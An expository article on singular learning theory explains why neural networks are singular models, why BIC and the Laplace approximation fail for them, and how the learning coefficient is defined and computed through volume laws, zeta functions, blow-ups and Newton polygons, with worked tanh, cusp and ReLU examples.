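# Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

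## Regular and singular models, and why neural networks are singular

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe began in the late 1990s. It describes Bayesian inference in models where many different parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind, as are most other models with layers or hidden variables. Classical large-sample theory assumes that each parameter setting gives a different distribution, and several of its best-known formulas are incorrect when that assumption fails. Watanabe's replacement uses algebraic geometry. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, takes the place of half the number of parameters in the classical theory, and researchers now estimate a local version of it in trained networks.

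### Likelihood, loss, prior and posterior

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p(x|w)$, one for each setting $w$ of $d$ real-valued parameters. In a neural network $w$ is the list of weights. The data $x_1,\dots,x_n$ come from an unknown distribution $q(x)$, the true distribution. The likelihood of $w$ is the probability (or density) that the model gives to the observed data at that setting, which for independent observations is the product of the $p(x_i|w)$. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging turns it into the training loss:

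$$L_n(w) = -\frac{\log p(x_1|w)+\dots+\log p(x_n|w)}{n}.$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the $w$ that minimises $L_n$. The population loss $L(w)$ is the average of the same quantity over fresh data from $q$. If a network predicts $y$ from $x$ with output $f(x,w)$ and the model adds Gaussian noise of variance one, the loss is half the mean squared error plus a constant, so least-squares training is a search for the maximum-likelihood estimate.

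The Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over data from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The population loss $L(w)$ equals this divergence plus the entropy of $q$, which does not depend on $w$. We define $K(w)$ as $L(w)$ minus its minimum. Statisticians call the truth realizable when some setting of $w$ reproduces it, and in that case $K(w)$ equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

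Bayesian inference adds a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over the parameters before any data are observed. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, the distribution after the data are observed, is proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$. Its normalizing constant is the marginal likelihood, $\int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw$, which is the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data. Bayesians compare models by their marginal likelihood, usually through its negative logarithm, the free energy $F_n$.

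The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the Fisher information matrix $I(w)$ is the average of $\partial_i \log p$ times $\partial_j \log p$, where $\partial_i$ is the derivative in the $i$-th parameter. For a direction $v$ in parameter space, $v^{\top}I(w)\,v$ measures how strongly the model's distribution changes with a small step along $v$. If it is zero, the step doesn't change the distribution to first order.

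### The two kinds of model

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameter settings must always give different distributions, and $I(w)$ must be positive definite everywhere, meaning that $v^{\top}I(w)\,v > 0$ for every nonzero $v$. Any other model is singular. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) points out that logistic regression on a single varying input is regular, but adding two parameters to make it a one-layer network makes the Fisher information matrix non-invertible over a wide range of parameter settings. The singular models listed in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) cover most of machine learning, including neural networks, mixture models, matrix factorization, and topic models.

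Regularity buys a great deal. Around the single best setting $w_0$ the function $K$ is a quadratic bowl, with curvature given by its matrix of second derivatives $H$, the Hessian. As $n$ grows the posterior becomes a Gaussian centred near $w_0$ with covariance $H^{-1}/n$. The Laplace approximation consists of putting the bowl in place of $K$ and doing the Gaussian integral:

$$\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; \varphi(w_0)\,\Big(\frac{2\pi}{n}\Big)^{d/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det H}}.$$

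The negative logarithm of the right-hand side is $(d/2)\log n$ plus terms that do not grow with $n$. Adding the training loss at the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat w$ gives $nL_n(\hat w) + (d/2)\log n$, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. BIC adds the same penalty, $(1/2)\log n$, for every parameter, regardless of what the parameter does in the model.

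### One hidden unit and nothing to learn

The smallest network in which all this breaks has one hidden unit and two parameters:

$$y = a\tanh(bx) + \text{noise}.$$

*Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) opens its survey of singular models with the model $y = a\tanh(bx) + \text{noise}$. Let the noise and the input $x$ both be standard normal, and let the true function be zero, so that the outputs are pure noise. Then $K(a,b) = \tfrac12 a^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh^2(bx)]$. This is zero whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$, so the optimal parameters form two lines that cross at the origin. The optimal set is not a smooth curve there, and geometers call such a point a singularity.

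The entries of the Fisher matrix here are averages of products of the output's derivatives, which are $\tanh(bx)$ with respect to $a$ and $ax/\cosh^2(bx)$ with respect to $b$. On the line $a=0$, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, so the matrix has a zero eigenvalue in the $b$ direction. On the line $b=0$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is zero, so the zero eigenvalue is in the $a$ direction. Both derivatives are zero where the lines cross, so the whole matrix is zero there.

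Maximum likelihood fails first. Fix any nonzero $b$ and write $t_i=\tanh(bx_i)$. The model is now linear in $a$, least squares gives $\hat a = \sum y_it_i/\sum t_i^2$, and the log likelihood gains $\tfrac12 Y(b)^2$ over the zero function, where

$$Y(b) = \frac{\sum y_i t_i}{\sqrt{\sum t_i^2}}.$$

Since the $y_i$ are noise, $Y(b)$ is a standard normal variable for every $b$ and at every sample size. The maximum-likelihood estimate takes the $b$ with the largest $Y(b)^2$, so the choice reflects only the noise. As the sample grows, $\hat a\tanh(\hat b x)$ shrinks towards the true function, which is zero, but $\hat b$ does not converge. The estimate is also not unique for a fixed dataset, because $(-a,-b)$ fits as well as $(a,b)$.

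The posterior is not Gaussian, even approximately. Near the origin $\tanh(bx)$ is close to $bx$, so $K$ is close to $\tfrac12a^2b^2$, and under a flat prior the posterior is roughly proportional to $e^{-na^2b^2/2}$. At a fixed $b$ this is a bell curve in $a$ with standard deviation $1/(|b|\sqrt n)$. With 10,000 observations, the standard deviation is 0.01 at $b=1$ and 0.1 at $b=0.1$. The posterior is therefore shaped like a cross with arms that thicken towards the middle, and more data make the arms thinner but not shorter. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) plots the posterior of a two-parameter tanh network and calls such posteriors "decidedly not Gaussian". The same happens with mixtures. The web notes *Regular and Singular Models* repeat a simulation of Watanabe's with twelve samples of 1,000 observations each, and get twelve clouds stretched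 in different ways.

As for the Laplace approximation, the determinant of $H$ is zero at every optimal point, so the formula divides by zero. BIC contains no determinant and still returns a number, a penalty of $\log n$ for the two parameters. It is the wrong number. Take a uniform prior on the square from $-1$ to $1$, use $\tfrac12a^2b^2$ for $K$, and leave out sampling noise, which only shifts the answer by an amount that does not grow with $n$. Substituting $t=|ab|$ reduces the integral to

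$$\int_0^1 (-\log t)\,e^{-nt^2/2}\,dt.$$

| $n$ | Negative log of the integral | BIC penalty, $\log n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 9.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.66 | 13.82 |

BIC drops constants, so the fair comparison is between the increases: 1.94 against 4.61. (The true coefficient of $\log n$ is 1/2 rather than 1, with a smaller correction in $\log\log n$.)

In a large network the error is enormous, because $d$ can be in the billions. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, observe that anyone who selected models by BIC would almost never choose a deep network, but that BIC relies on an approximation valid only for regular models. They also tried the Laplace approximation on small ReLU networks (ReLU is the activation that passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero). They froze the early layers at their trained values and applied Bayesian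 inference only to the last layers, which had at most 18 weights. The Laplace approximation gave prediction errors at least ten times those of the other schemes they compared. This is more an illustration than a test, because the networks were tiny and the true function was itself one such network.

BIC can select the right network even when its estimate of the free energy is wrong. According to *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (2008), if the weights stay within fixed bounds, BIC finds the true number of hidden units as the data grow. This works even if the penalty is too large, because the spurious gain in fit from surplus units stays bounded and a penalty that grows with $\log n$ eventually exceeds it. BIC does not, however, give the actual evidence for a model at a realistic sample size.

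### Where the degeneracy in real networks comes from

Some of the redundancy in a network is symmetry, present at every setting of the weights. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function. Neither does flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit, including any bias. A layer of ten tanh units therefore has $2^{10}\cdot 10!$ equivalent settings, about 3.7 billion. By definition, this already makes the model singular, and Pepin Lehalleur (2024), in *Singular learning theory*, says the same of any model with symmetries. But these copies are separate points, so the classical theory may still hold around each one, and counting them changes the free energy only by a constant.

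ReLU networks have a continuous symmetry too. Multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive number $c$ and dividing the weights out of it by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. This gives one flat direction per hidden unit everywhere, which is why Murfet and colleagues find the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network degenerate at all nontrivial weights. Two consecutive linear layers with matrices $A$ and $B$ have a larger symmetry of the same kind, since any invertible $G$ can go between them: $BA = (BG^{-1})(GA)$. Rescaling alone is a fairly mild source of degeneracy, because fixing the length of each unit's incoming weight vector removes it and leaves a model with fewer parameters that may be regular at the settings that matter.

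The degeneracy of the tanh cross, by contrast, depends on the data. If the model stays the same but the true function changes from zero to $\tanh(x)$, $K$ vanishes only at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The Fisher matrix is positive definite at both points, and the textbook theory applies apart from the sign flip. Watanabe therefore also defines a true distribution as regular *for* a model when there is one optimal setting and the Hessian there is positive definite.

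Larger networks can degenerate in several ways at particular parameter settings. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value. A tanh unit with zero incoming weights leaves its outgoing weight free, and so does a ReLU unit that is inactive on every input in the data. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. When the product $BA$ of two linear layers has lower rank than the width of the layer between them allows, the weights can move in directions beyond those $G$ accounts for without changing the product. The smallest case is a product of two numbers, $ab=0$, which gives the same cross as before.

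Amari and colleagues cite proofs that, in networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, dead units and units that match up to sign are the only sources of ambiguity beyond the symmetries, apart from a special case with bias terms. Kenji Fukumizu showed in 1996 that the Fisher matrix is positive definite when a network is "irreducible", which in effect means that no smaller network computes the same function. So a tanh network of this kind is degenerate where it is larger than it needs to be to compute its function.

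A tanh network can behave like a singular model at large sample sizes even when its best parameters are not exactly degenerate. Real data do not come from a small tanh network, so the best parameters of a large one will almost never lie exactly on the degenerate set, and the classical theory may hold in the limit. But suppose the true function is $\varepsilon x$ instead of zero. The posterior then penalises the cross by a factor of $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$, which stays close to one until $n$ is of the order of $2/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 20,000 observations for a single unit, and below that the posterior still looks like a cross. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, states that in deep learning the rank of the Hessian near trained weights is generally far below the number of parameters.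 Since a numerical computation can hardly distinguish a tiny eigenvalue from zero, this is better evidence for approximate degeneracy than for exact degeneracy.

### From mixture tests to algebraic geometry

Statisticians ran into these problems long before neural networks made them common. Amari and colleagues trace them to 1939, when Harold Hotelling and Hermann Weyl remarked on the odd behaviour of tests for whether data come from one Gaussian or a mixture of two. The usual test compares twice the gain in log likelihood from the larger model with a chi-squared distribution. Under a singular model the statistic is instead the maximum of a random function, like $Y(b)^2$ above, and it need not converge as the sample size $n$ grows. John Hartigan argued in 1985 that for the mixture it grows like $\log\log n$, and Fukumizu (2003) derived growth like $\log n$ for multilayer networks under certain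 conditions. *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (2010) obtained a limiting distribution for networks whose parameters stay in a suitable bounded set.

Engineers had the same problem when choosing the size of a network. In 1993 Katsuyuki Hagiwara and two colleagues used the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty proportional to the number of parameters, to decide how many hidden units to include. The criterion worked badly, and they identified the singular structure of the model as the cause. Amari and colleagues argue that such cases are everywhere in layered models, although textbooks had mostly set them aside as pathological.

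Watanabe took a Bayesian approach, which averages over the posterior instead of searching for a single best parameter setting. In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* (1999), he proved that the average free energy, minus the log loss of the true distribution, grows as a rational number times $\log n$, up to a $\log\log n$ term and a bounded remainder. That rational number, now called the learning coefficient, is at most $d/2$, and resolution of singularities, a tool from algebraic geometry, gives a procedure for computing it. His example was a four-parameter model with two tanh units and a true function of zero, for which the BIC penalty would be $2\log n$ and the theorem gives $\tfrac23\log n$. He published related results in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999) and a journal paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001).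 His 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* set out the general theory, including how the free energy varies between random samples, and remains the standard reference for the proofs.

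## The learning coefficient and how resolution of singularities gives it

The rational number in Watanabe's 1999 theorem measures how fast the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerated error goes to zero. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all settings with $K(w)\le\varepsilon$, that is, with a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Under a uniform prior this is the volume of that set as a share of the whole parameter space. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives a law for small $\varepsilon$:

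$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and the integer $m$ is its multiplicity. Geometers call $\lambda$ the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. When $\lambda$ is small, a lot of parameter space stays nearly optimal even when the tolerance is tiny.

### The volume law for a bowl and for a cross

In a regular model, $K$ is a quadratic bowl around its single minimum, so the set where $K\le\varepsilon$ is an ellipsoid whose $d$ axes have lengths proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Its volume is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, which gives $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$. The curvature of the bowl affects only the constant $c$.

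When the prior is positive, Watanabe's upper bound of $d/2$ on $\lambda$ holds because $K$ rises at most quadratically near a minimum in the interior of the parameter space, so the nearly optimal set contains a ball with radius proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Watanabe adds that $\lambda$ is strictly below $d/2$ if the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at some optimal point where the prior is positive.

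Now take the tanh unit with a true function of zero. On the square from $-1$ to $1$, $K(a,b)$ lies between two constant multiples of $a^2b^2$, and constant multiples change neither $\lambda$ nor $m$, so we can work with $a^2b^2$ itself. The condition $a^2b^2\le\varepsilon$ says that $|b|\le\sqrt\varepsilon/|a|$, which is no restriction at all when $|a|\le\sqrt\varepsilon$. Under a uniform prior this gives

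$$V(\varepsilon)=\sqrt\varepsilon+\int_{\sqrt\varepsilon}^1\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{a}\,da=\sqrt\varepsilon\,\Big(1-\tfrac12\log\varepsilon\Big).$$

So $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$, against $d/2=1$ for a regular model with two parameters. The difference in volume is large:

| $\varepsilon$ | Share of the square with $a^2b^2\le\varepsilon$ | Share with $a^2+b^2\le\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
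| $10^{-6}$ | 0.79% | 0.000079% |

When the tolerance falls 100-fold, the volume for the bowl also falls 100-fold, but the volume for the cross falls only sevenfold.

These two numbers also determine the integral $\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$, which BIC estimated incorrectly for this model. The factor $e^{-nK}$ is close to one where $K$ is well below $1/n$ and close to zero where $K$ is well above it, so the integral behaves like $V(1/n)$. Pepin Lehalleur gives its size as a constant times $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. For the tanh unit, the integral's negative logarithm should rise by $\tfrac12\log 100-\log 1.5$, or about 1.90, between 10,000 and 1,000,000 observations, compared with 1.94 in the direct calculation.

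### The zeta function

Measuring the volume directly is hard when the optimal set has a complicated shape. Watanabe's proofs use an integral that carries the same information:

$$\zeta(z)=\int K(w)^z\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The integral converges whenever $z$ has a positive real part. For negative real $z$, the integrand $K^z$ is infinite on the optimal set, and the integral diverges once $z$ is negative enough. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) defines $\lambda$ as this threshold, the largest $s$ up to which $K^{-s}$ has a finite integral near the given point.

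The formula for $\zeta$ nevertheless extends past that point to a function on the whole complex plane, except at isolated poles, where it becomes infinite. Near a pole of order $m$ at $z_0$, the function grows like $1/(z-z_0)^m$. For $K=w^2$, one way to make the extension is to integrate by parts. The second derivative of $K^{z+1}$ is $(2z+2)(2z+1)K^z$, so this expresses $\zeta(z)$ through an integral of $K^{z+1}$, which converges further to the left. According to Watanabe, every analytic $K$ has a differential operator and a polynomial that can be used in the same way. The largest pole of $\zeta$ is at $-\lambda$ and has order $m$.

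To see why this agrees with the volume law, group the parameters by their value of $K$. The prior mass with $K$ between $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon+d\varepsilon$ is $V'(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$, so $\zeta(z)=\int\varepsilon^z\,V'(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$. The leading part of $V'(\varepsilon)$ is $c\lambda\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$, and

$$\int_0^1\varepsilon^{z+\lambda-1}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{(m-1)!}{(z+\lambda)^m}.$$

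This has a pole of order $m$ at $z=-\lambda$. The smaller terms of $V'$ give poles further left, or of lower order at the same place. Conversely, an inverse Mellin transform, a relative of the inverse Fourier transform, recovers $V$ from $\zeta$, and the pole furthest to the right gives the term of $V$ that shrinks most slowly.

For the tanh cross the integral splits into two identical factors:

$$\zeta(z)=\Big(\int_0^1a^{2z}\,da\Big)^2=\frac{1}{(2z+1)^2}.$$

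The pole is at $-1/2$ and has order 2, as it should.

### Monomials and Hironaka's theorem

That calculation was easy because $a^2b^2$ is a monomial, a product of powers of the coordinates. Suppose more generally that $K=u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$ and that the density to integrate against is $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. The zeta function is again a product, with one factor for each coordinate:

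$$\int_0^1u_j^{2k_jz+h_j}\,du_j=\frac{1}{2k_jz+h_j+1}.$$

Each factor has a pole at $-(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. The largest pole comes from the smallest ratio $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, and its order is the number of coordinates with that ratio.

Most functions $K$ are not monomials in any ordinary coordinates. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a substitution $w=g(u)$, from a new space into the old one, can always make them monomials locally. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) states the theorem in full. Away from the optimal set, $g$ matches the points of the two spaces one to one. On the optimal set, it may collapse a whole curve or surface of the new space to a single point. Near every point that $g$ sends to the optimal set, $K(g(u))$ is a monomial times a factor that is never zero. The same holds for the Jacobian determinant $g'(u)$, the factor by which the substitution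 stretches or shrinks volume.

A substitution doesn't change the value of an integral as long as the Jacobian goes in. So $\zeta$ becomes a sum of monomial integrals, one for each patch of coordinates (a "chart") on the new space, and

$$\lambda=\min_{\text{charts}}\,\min_j\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}.$$

Here $h_j$ is the power of $u_j$ in the product of the Jacobian and the prior, and the ratio for a coordinate that doesn't appear in $K$ counts as infinity. The multiplicity $m$ is the largest number of coordinates in one chart whose ratios equal this minimum. Since the parameter set is compact (closed and bounded), finitely many charts are enough, so $\lambda$ is the smallest of finitely many ratios of whole numbers and is therefore rational. Every resolution of $K$ gives the same $\lambda$ and $m$, because the volume law defines both numbers without reference to a resolution.

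### One blow-up for a bowl, three for a cusp

Hironaka's substitution is a chain of simpler steps called blow-ups. A blow-up at a point of the plane replaces that point with the set of all lines through it. At the origin, the blow-up is given by $a=u$ and $b=uv$, where $v is the slope of the line from the origin to $(a,b)$ and $u$ is the position along that line. The vertical line needs another chart, with the roles of $a$ and $b$ swapped. The map from $(u,v)$ to $(a,b)$ sends every point with $u=0$ to the origin. Two curves that crossed at the origin with different slopes meet the line $u=0$ at different heights in the new coordinates, so the blow-up separates them. The map also multiplies area by its Jacobian, $|u|$, so it shrinks area near that line.

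This blow-up turns the bowl $K=a^2+b^2$, which is not a monomial, into $u^2(1+v^2)$, a monomial times a factor that is never zero. The power of $u$ is 2 in $K$ and 1 in the Jacobian, so the ratio is $(1+1)/2=1$. The other chart gives the same ratio, so $\lambda=1=d/2$, whereas leaving out the Jacobian would give 1/2.

A harder case is a Gaussian with variance one and mean $a^2-b^3$, where the true mean is zero. Apart from a factor of one half, $K=(a^2-b^3)^2$. The optimal set is the curve $a^2=b^3$, which has a cusp (a sharp point) at the origin. Elsewhere on the curve, $t=a^2-b^3$ has a nonzero gradient and can serve as a coordinate, so $K=t^2$ and the local learning coefficient is 1/2.

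The cusp itself takes three blow-ups:

- Put $a=uv$ and $b=v$. Then $K=v^4(u^2-v)^2$ and the Jacobian is $|v|$. The curve $v=u^2$ is smooth now, but it touches the line $v=0$ without crossing it, so $K$ is not yet a monomial at the origin.
- Put $v=us$. Then $K=u^6s^4(u-s)^2$ and the total Jacobian is $u^2|s|$. The lines $u=0$, $s=0$ and $s=u$ all pass through one point, and two coordinates cannot describe three lines as a monomial.
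- Put $s=ut$. Then $K=u^{12}t^4(1-t)^2$ and the total Jacobian is $u^4|t|$. The lines $t=0$ and $t=1$ cross $u=0$ at different points, so $K$ is a monomial near each crossing, up to a nonzero factor.

The three steps together amount to $a=u^3t$ and $b=u^2t$, and one can check the result by substituting directly.

| Factor of $K$ | Power in $K$ | Power in Jacobian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 12 | 4 | 5/12 |
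| $t$ | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $1-t$ (the original curve) | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The charts left out here contain one more factor, with powers 6 and 2, and its ratio is also 1/2. So $\lambda=5/12$ and $m=1$ at the cusp. A rough volume estimate gives the same $\lambda$, since near the cusp $K$ stays of order $\varepsilon$ for $|a|$ up to about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $|b|$ up to about $\varepsilon^{1/6}$, a box with area of order $\varepsilon^{5/12}$.

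The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest value at any optimal point, 5/12 here. A calculation at one optimal point therefore gives an upper bound on $\lambda$, and finding the exact value requires checking all of them (*Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, 2024). A point chosen at random on this curve would give 1/2. As $\varepsilon \to 0$, almost all of the nearly optimal volume concentrates near the cusp, but slowly, since the ratio of $\varepsilon^{5/12}$ to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ grows only tenfold when $\varepsilon$ falls by a factor of $10^{12}$. The local learning coefficient of a trained network builds on the value at a given point.

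The multiplicity is easy to confuse with the number of branches that meet at a point. Three lines meet at the origin in $K=a^2b^2(a+b)^2$. One blow-up turns this into $u^6v^2(1+v)^2$ with Jacobian $|u|$, so the ratios are 1/3 for $u$ and 1/2 for the other two factors. That makes $\lambda=1/3$ and $m=1$, since only one coordinate reaches the minimum. (The slides by Pepin Lehalleur list $m=3$, which appears to be a slip.)

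Hironaka's theorem comes with a procedure that always finishes, but it is rarely practical with more than a few parameters. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present what they believe is the first exact algorithm that works for every polynomial in two variables. It uses the Newton polygon instead of blow-ups. The polygon is drawn by plotting the exponents of $K$. For the cusp, $K = a^4-2a^2b^3+b^6$, so the points are $(4,0)$, $(2,3)$ and $(0,6)$. They lie on a line that meets the diagonal at $(12/5,12/5)$, and $\lambda$ is the reciprocal of that coordinate, $5/12$.

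Reading $\lambda$ off the polygon is only valid in suitable coordinates. For $K=(a-b)^2$, the polygon meets the diagonal at $(1,1)$, which would give $\lambda=1$. The correct value is 1/2, because $K=u^2$ in the coordinate $u=a-b$. The algorithm changes coordinates until the reading is valid, and handles separately the cases where the changes would never end.

In larger models, researchers lean on rules that simplify $K$ before any blow-up. Watanabe lists several:

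- If $K$ is a sum of functions of separate parameters, their learning coefficients add.
- If $K$ is a product of functions of separate parameters, the smallest coefficient wins.
- If $K$ is a sum of squares of functions, only the ideal that they generate matters, meaning the set of all combinations of them with analytic coefficients.

For example, $a$ and $a+b^2$ generate the same ideal as $a$ and $b^2$, so $a^2+(a+b^2)^2$ has the same learning coefficient as $a^2+b^4$, which is $1/2+1/4=3/4$. The derivations of exact coefficients for model families rely heavily on these rules. Published results on the complex version of the threshold are less helpful because, as *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) points out, complex thresholds cannot exceed one, while real ones can. For instance, the sum of squares of ten real variables has $\lambda=5$.

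### Counting flat directions does not give λ

If the optimal set is smooth and $K$ grows quadratically in every direction away from it, we can find $\lambda$ by counting the directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss, subtracting that number from $d$, and halving the result. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) treats the simplest example, a linear subspace. If $c$ independent directions lead away from the subspace, then $\lambda=c/2$.

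Otherwise the count can be wrong, because $\lambda$ also depends on how fast $K$ grows. The functions $a^2b^2$ and $a^2b^4$ vanish on the same cross and both have a zero Hessian at the origin, but the first has $\lambda=1/2$ and the second has $\lambda=1/4$. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses the second function to illustrate the volume law.

The count can also fail at a smooth point of the optimal set. Kurumadani works through a mixture of two binomial distributions, each with two trials. The parameters are the two success probabilities and the mixing weight, and the true distribution is a single binomial with success probability 1/2. At equal weights, after a change of coordinates, $K$ is $\theta_1^2+8\theta_2^4$ plus smaller terms, and the mixing weight is free. The optimal set nearby is a line in three dimensions, so counting its dimensions gives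 $(3-1)/2=1$. The Hessian has two zero eigenvalues, so counting those instead gives $(3-2)/2=1/2$. Two blow-ups show that the learning coefficient at that point is 3/4.

Half the rank of the Hessian is always a lower bound on $\lambda$ at a point. If the rank is $r$, a change of coordinates turns $K$ into a sum of $r$ squares plus a function of the remaining coordinates. The squares contribute $r/2$ to $\lambda$, and the remaining function can only add to it. At a smooth point of the optimal set, half the codimension of the set is an upper bound. The exact value depends on the higher-order terms of $K$, which the Hessian leaves out.

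### What coordinates and the prior can change

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by its Jacobian. On a compact set the Jacobian lies between two positive constants, so the new $V(\varepsilon)$ lies between two constant multiples of the old one. Lau and colleagues prove that this can change $c$ but not $\lambda$ or $m$. They note that some measures of flatness based on the Hessian do change when one rescales the weights of a ReLU network without changing its function. A blow-up is not such a change of coordinates, because its Jacobian is zero on the line it collapses, so the formula for $\lambda$ has to include the Jacobian.

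The same argument applies to the prior. If the prior's density lies between two positive constants near the optimal set, the prior affects only $c$. So a uniform prior and a Gaussian prior on the same compact set give the same learning coefficient.

A prior can affect $\lambda$ in two ways. It can exclude part of the optimal set. In the cusp model, for example, a prior that is zero in a neighbourhood of the origin raises $\lambda$ from 5/12 to 1/2. It can also go to zero on the optimal set, which adds to the powers $h_j$.

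Jeffreys' prior is the best-known example of the latter. Statisticians like it because it gives the same distribution in every coordinate system. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it is zero wherever that matrix is degenerate. For the tanh unit near the origin, expanding $\tanh(bx)$ to third order shows that the density is proportional to $|a|\,|b|^3$. The ratios become $(1+1)/2=1$ for $a$ and $(3+1)/2=2$ for $b$, so $\lambda$ rises from 1/2 to 1, the value for a regular model. Watanabe states that Jeffreys' prior always gives $\lambda\ge d/2$ in singular models. He advises against using it in these models because it makes prediction error far larger than other priors do.

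### Analyticity, and what happens with ReLU units

The theory above requires three conditions. $K$ must be analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. The parameter set must be compact, with a boundary that is described by finitely many analytic inequalities. The prior must be positive at the optimal points. This last condition can be relaxed, and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) uses the usual general version, in which the prior is a nonnegative analytic function times a smooth positive one. The prior can then have zeros like those of $|a|^2$, and $\lambda$ then depends on the prior as well as on $K$.

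The volume law can fail if $K$ is smooth but not analytic. For example, $K(w)=e^{-1/w^2}$, with $K(0)=0$, has derivatives of every order, but $K\le\varepsilon$ for all $|w|\le1/\sqrt{-\log\varepsilon}$. The length of this interval shrinks more slowly than any positive power of $\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon\to0$, so the law fails.

A tanh network with Gaussian noise meets the condition under mild assumptions on the inputs. A ReLU network may not, since ReLU has a kink at zero. Replace tanh by ReLU in the two-parameter example and keep the true function at zero. Then $K$ is $\tfrac12a^2b^2$ times the average of $x^2$ over the inputs that activate the unit, with inputs of the other sign counted as zero. Three kinds of input distribution give three different outcomes:

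| Inputs | $K$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | $\tfrac14a^2b^2$ everywhere | Analytic; $\lambda=1/2$, $m=2$ |
| Both signs, but lopsided | Different multiples of $a^2b^2$ for $b>0$ and $b<0$ | Not analytic; still $\lambda=1/2$, $m=2$ |
| Always positive | Zero for every $b<0$ | $V(\varepsilon)$ never falls below one half, so $\lambda=0$ |

In the lopsided case, the kink doesn't change $\lambda$ because $K$ lies between two multiples of $a^2b^2$. Watanabe similarly notes that the theory still holds if $K$ is an analytic function times a positive function that need not be analytic. With positive inputs, however, a ReLU unit can be inactive on all the data, so $K$ can vanish on an open set, which gives $\lambda=0$. The standard theory never gives this value because a nonzero analytic function on a connected region cannot vanish on an open set.

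For deeper networks, *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for any fixed set of inputs, the output is an analytic function of the weights on each of finitely many open pieces of parameter space, which together cover all of it except a set of volume zero. But the most degenerate parameters can lie on the boundaries between pieces, as the line $b=0$ does in the example, and the result doesn't cover those boundaries.

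A more general route replaces analyticity with a weaker kind of regularity. *An Inertial Newton Algorithm for Deep Learning* (2019) explains that training losses built from ReLU, tanh and most other common activations are "tame", a condition that rules out shapes with infinitely many wiggles. Piecewise polynomial functions are tame, and so are the subanalytic functions, a larger class built from analytic inequalities. A theorem of Comte, Lion and Rolin, restated in *Global Complexification of Real Analytic Restricted Log-Exp-Analytic Functions* (2022), says that integrating a subanalytic function over some of its variables gives a sum of products of subanalytic functions and their logarithms. *Stability under integration of sums of products of real globally subanalytic functions* (2009) shows that integrating such a sum gives another sum of the same form.

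The volume $V(\varepsilon)$ is an integral of this type whenever $K$ is subanalytic and the prior is uniform on a box. Near zero, a subanalytic function of one variable behaves like a rational power, so the leading term of $V(\varepsilon)$ is a constant times $\varepsilon^\lambda(-\log\varepsilon)^j$, with $\lambda$ rational and $j$ a whole number. This covers a ReLU network with squared error when the inputs are uniform on a box and the true function is also a ReLU network, because $K$ is then a piecewise rational function of the weights.

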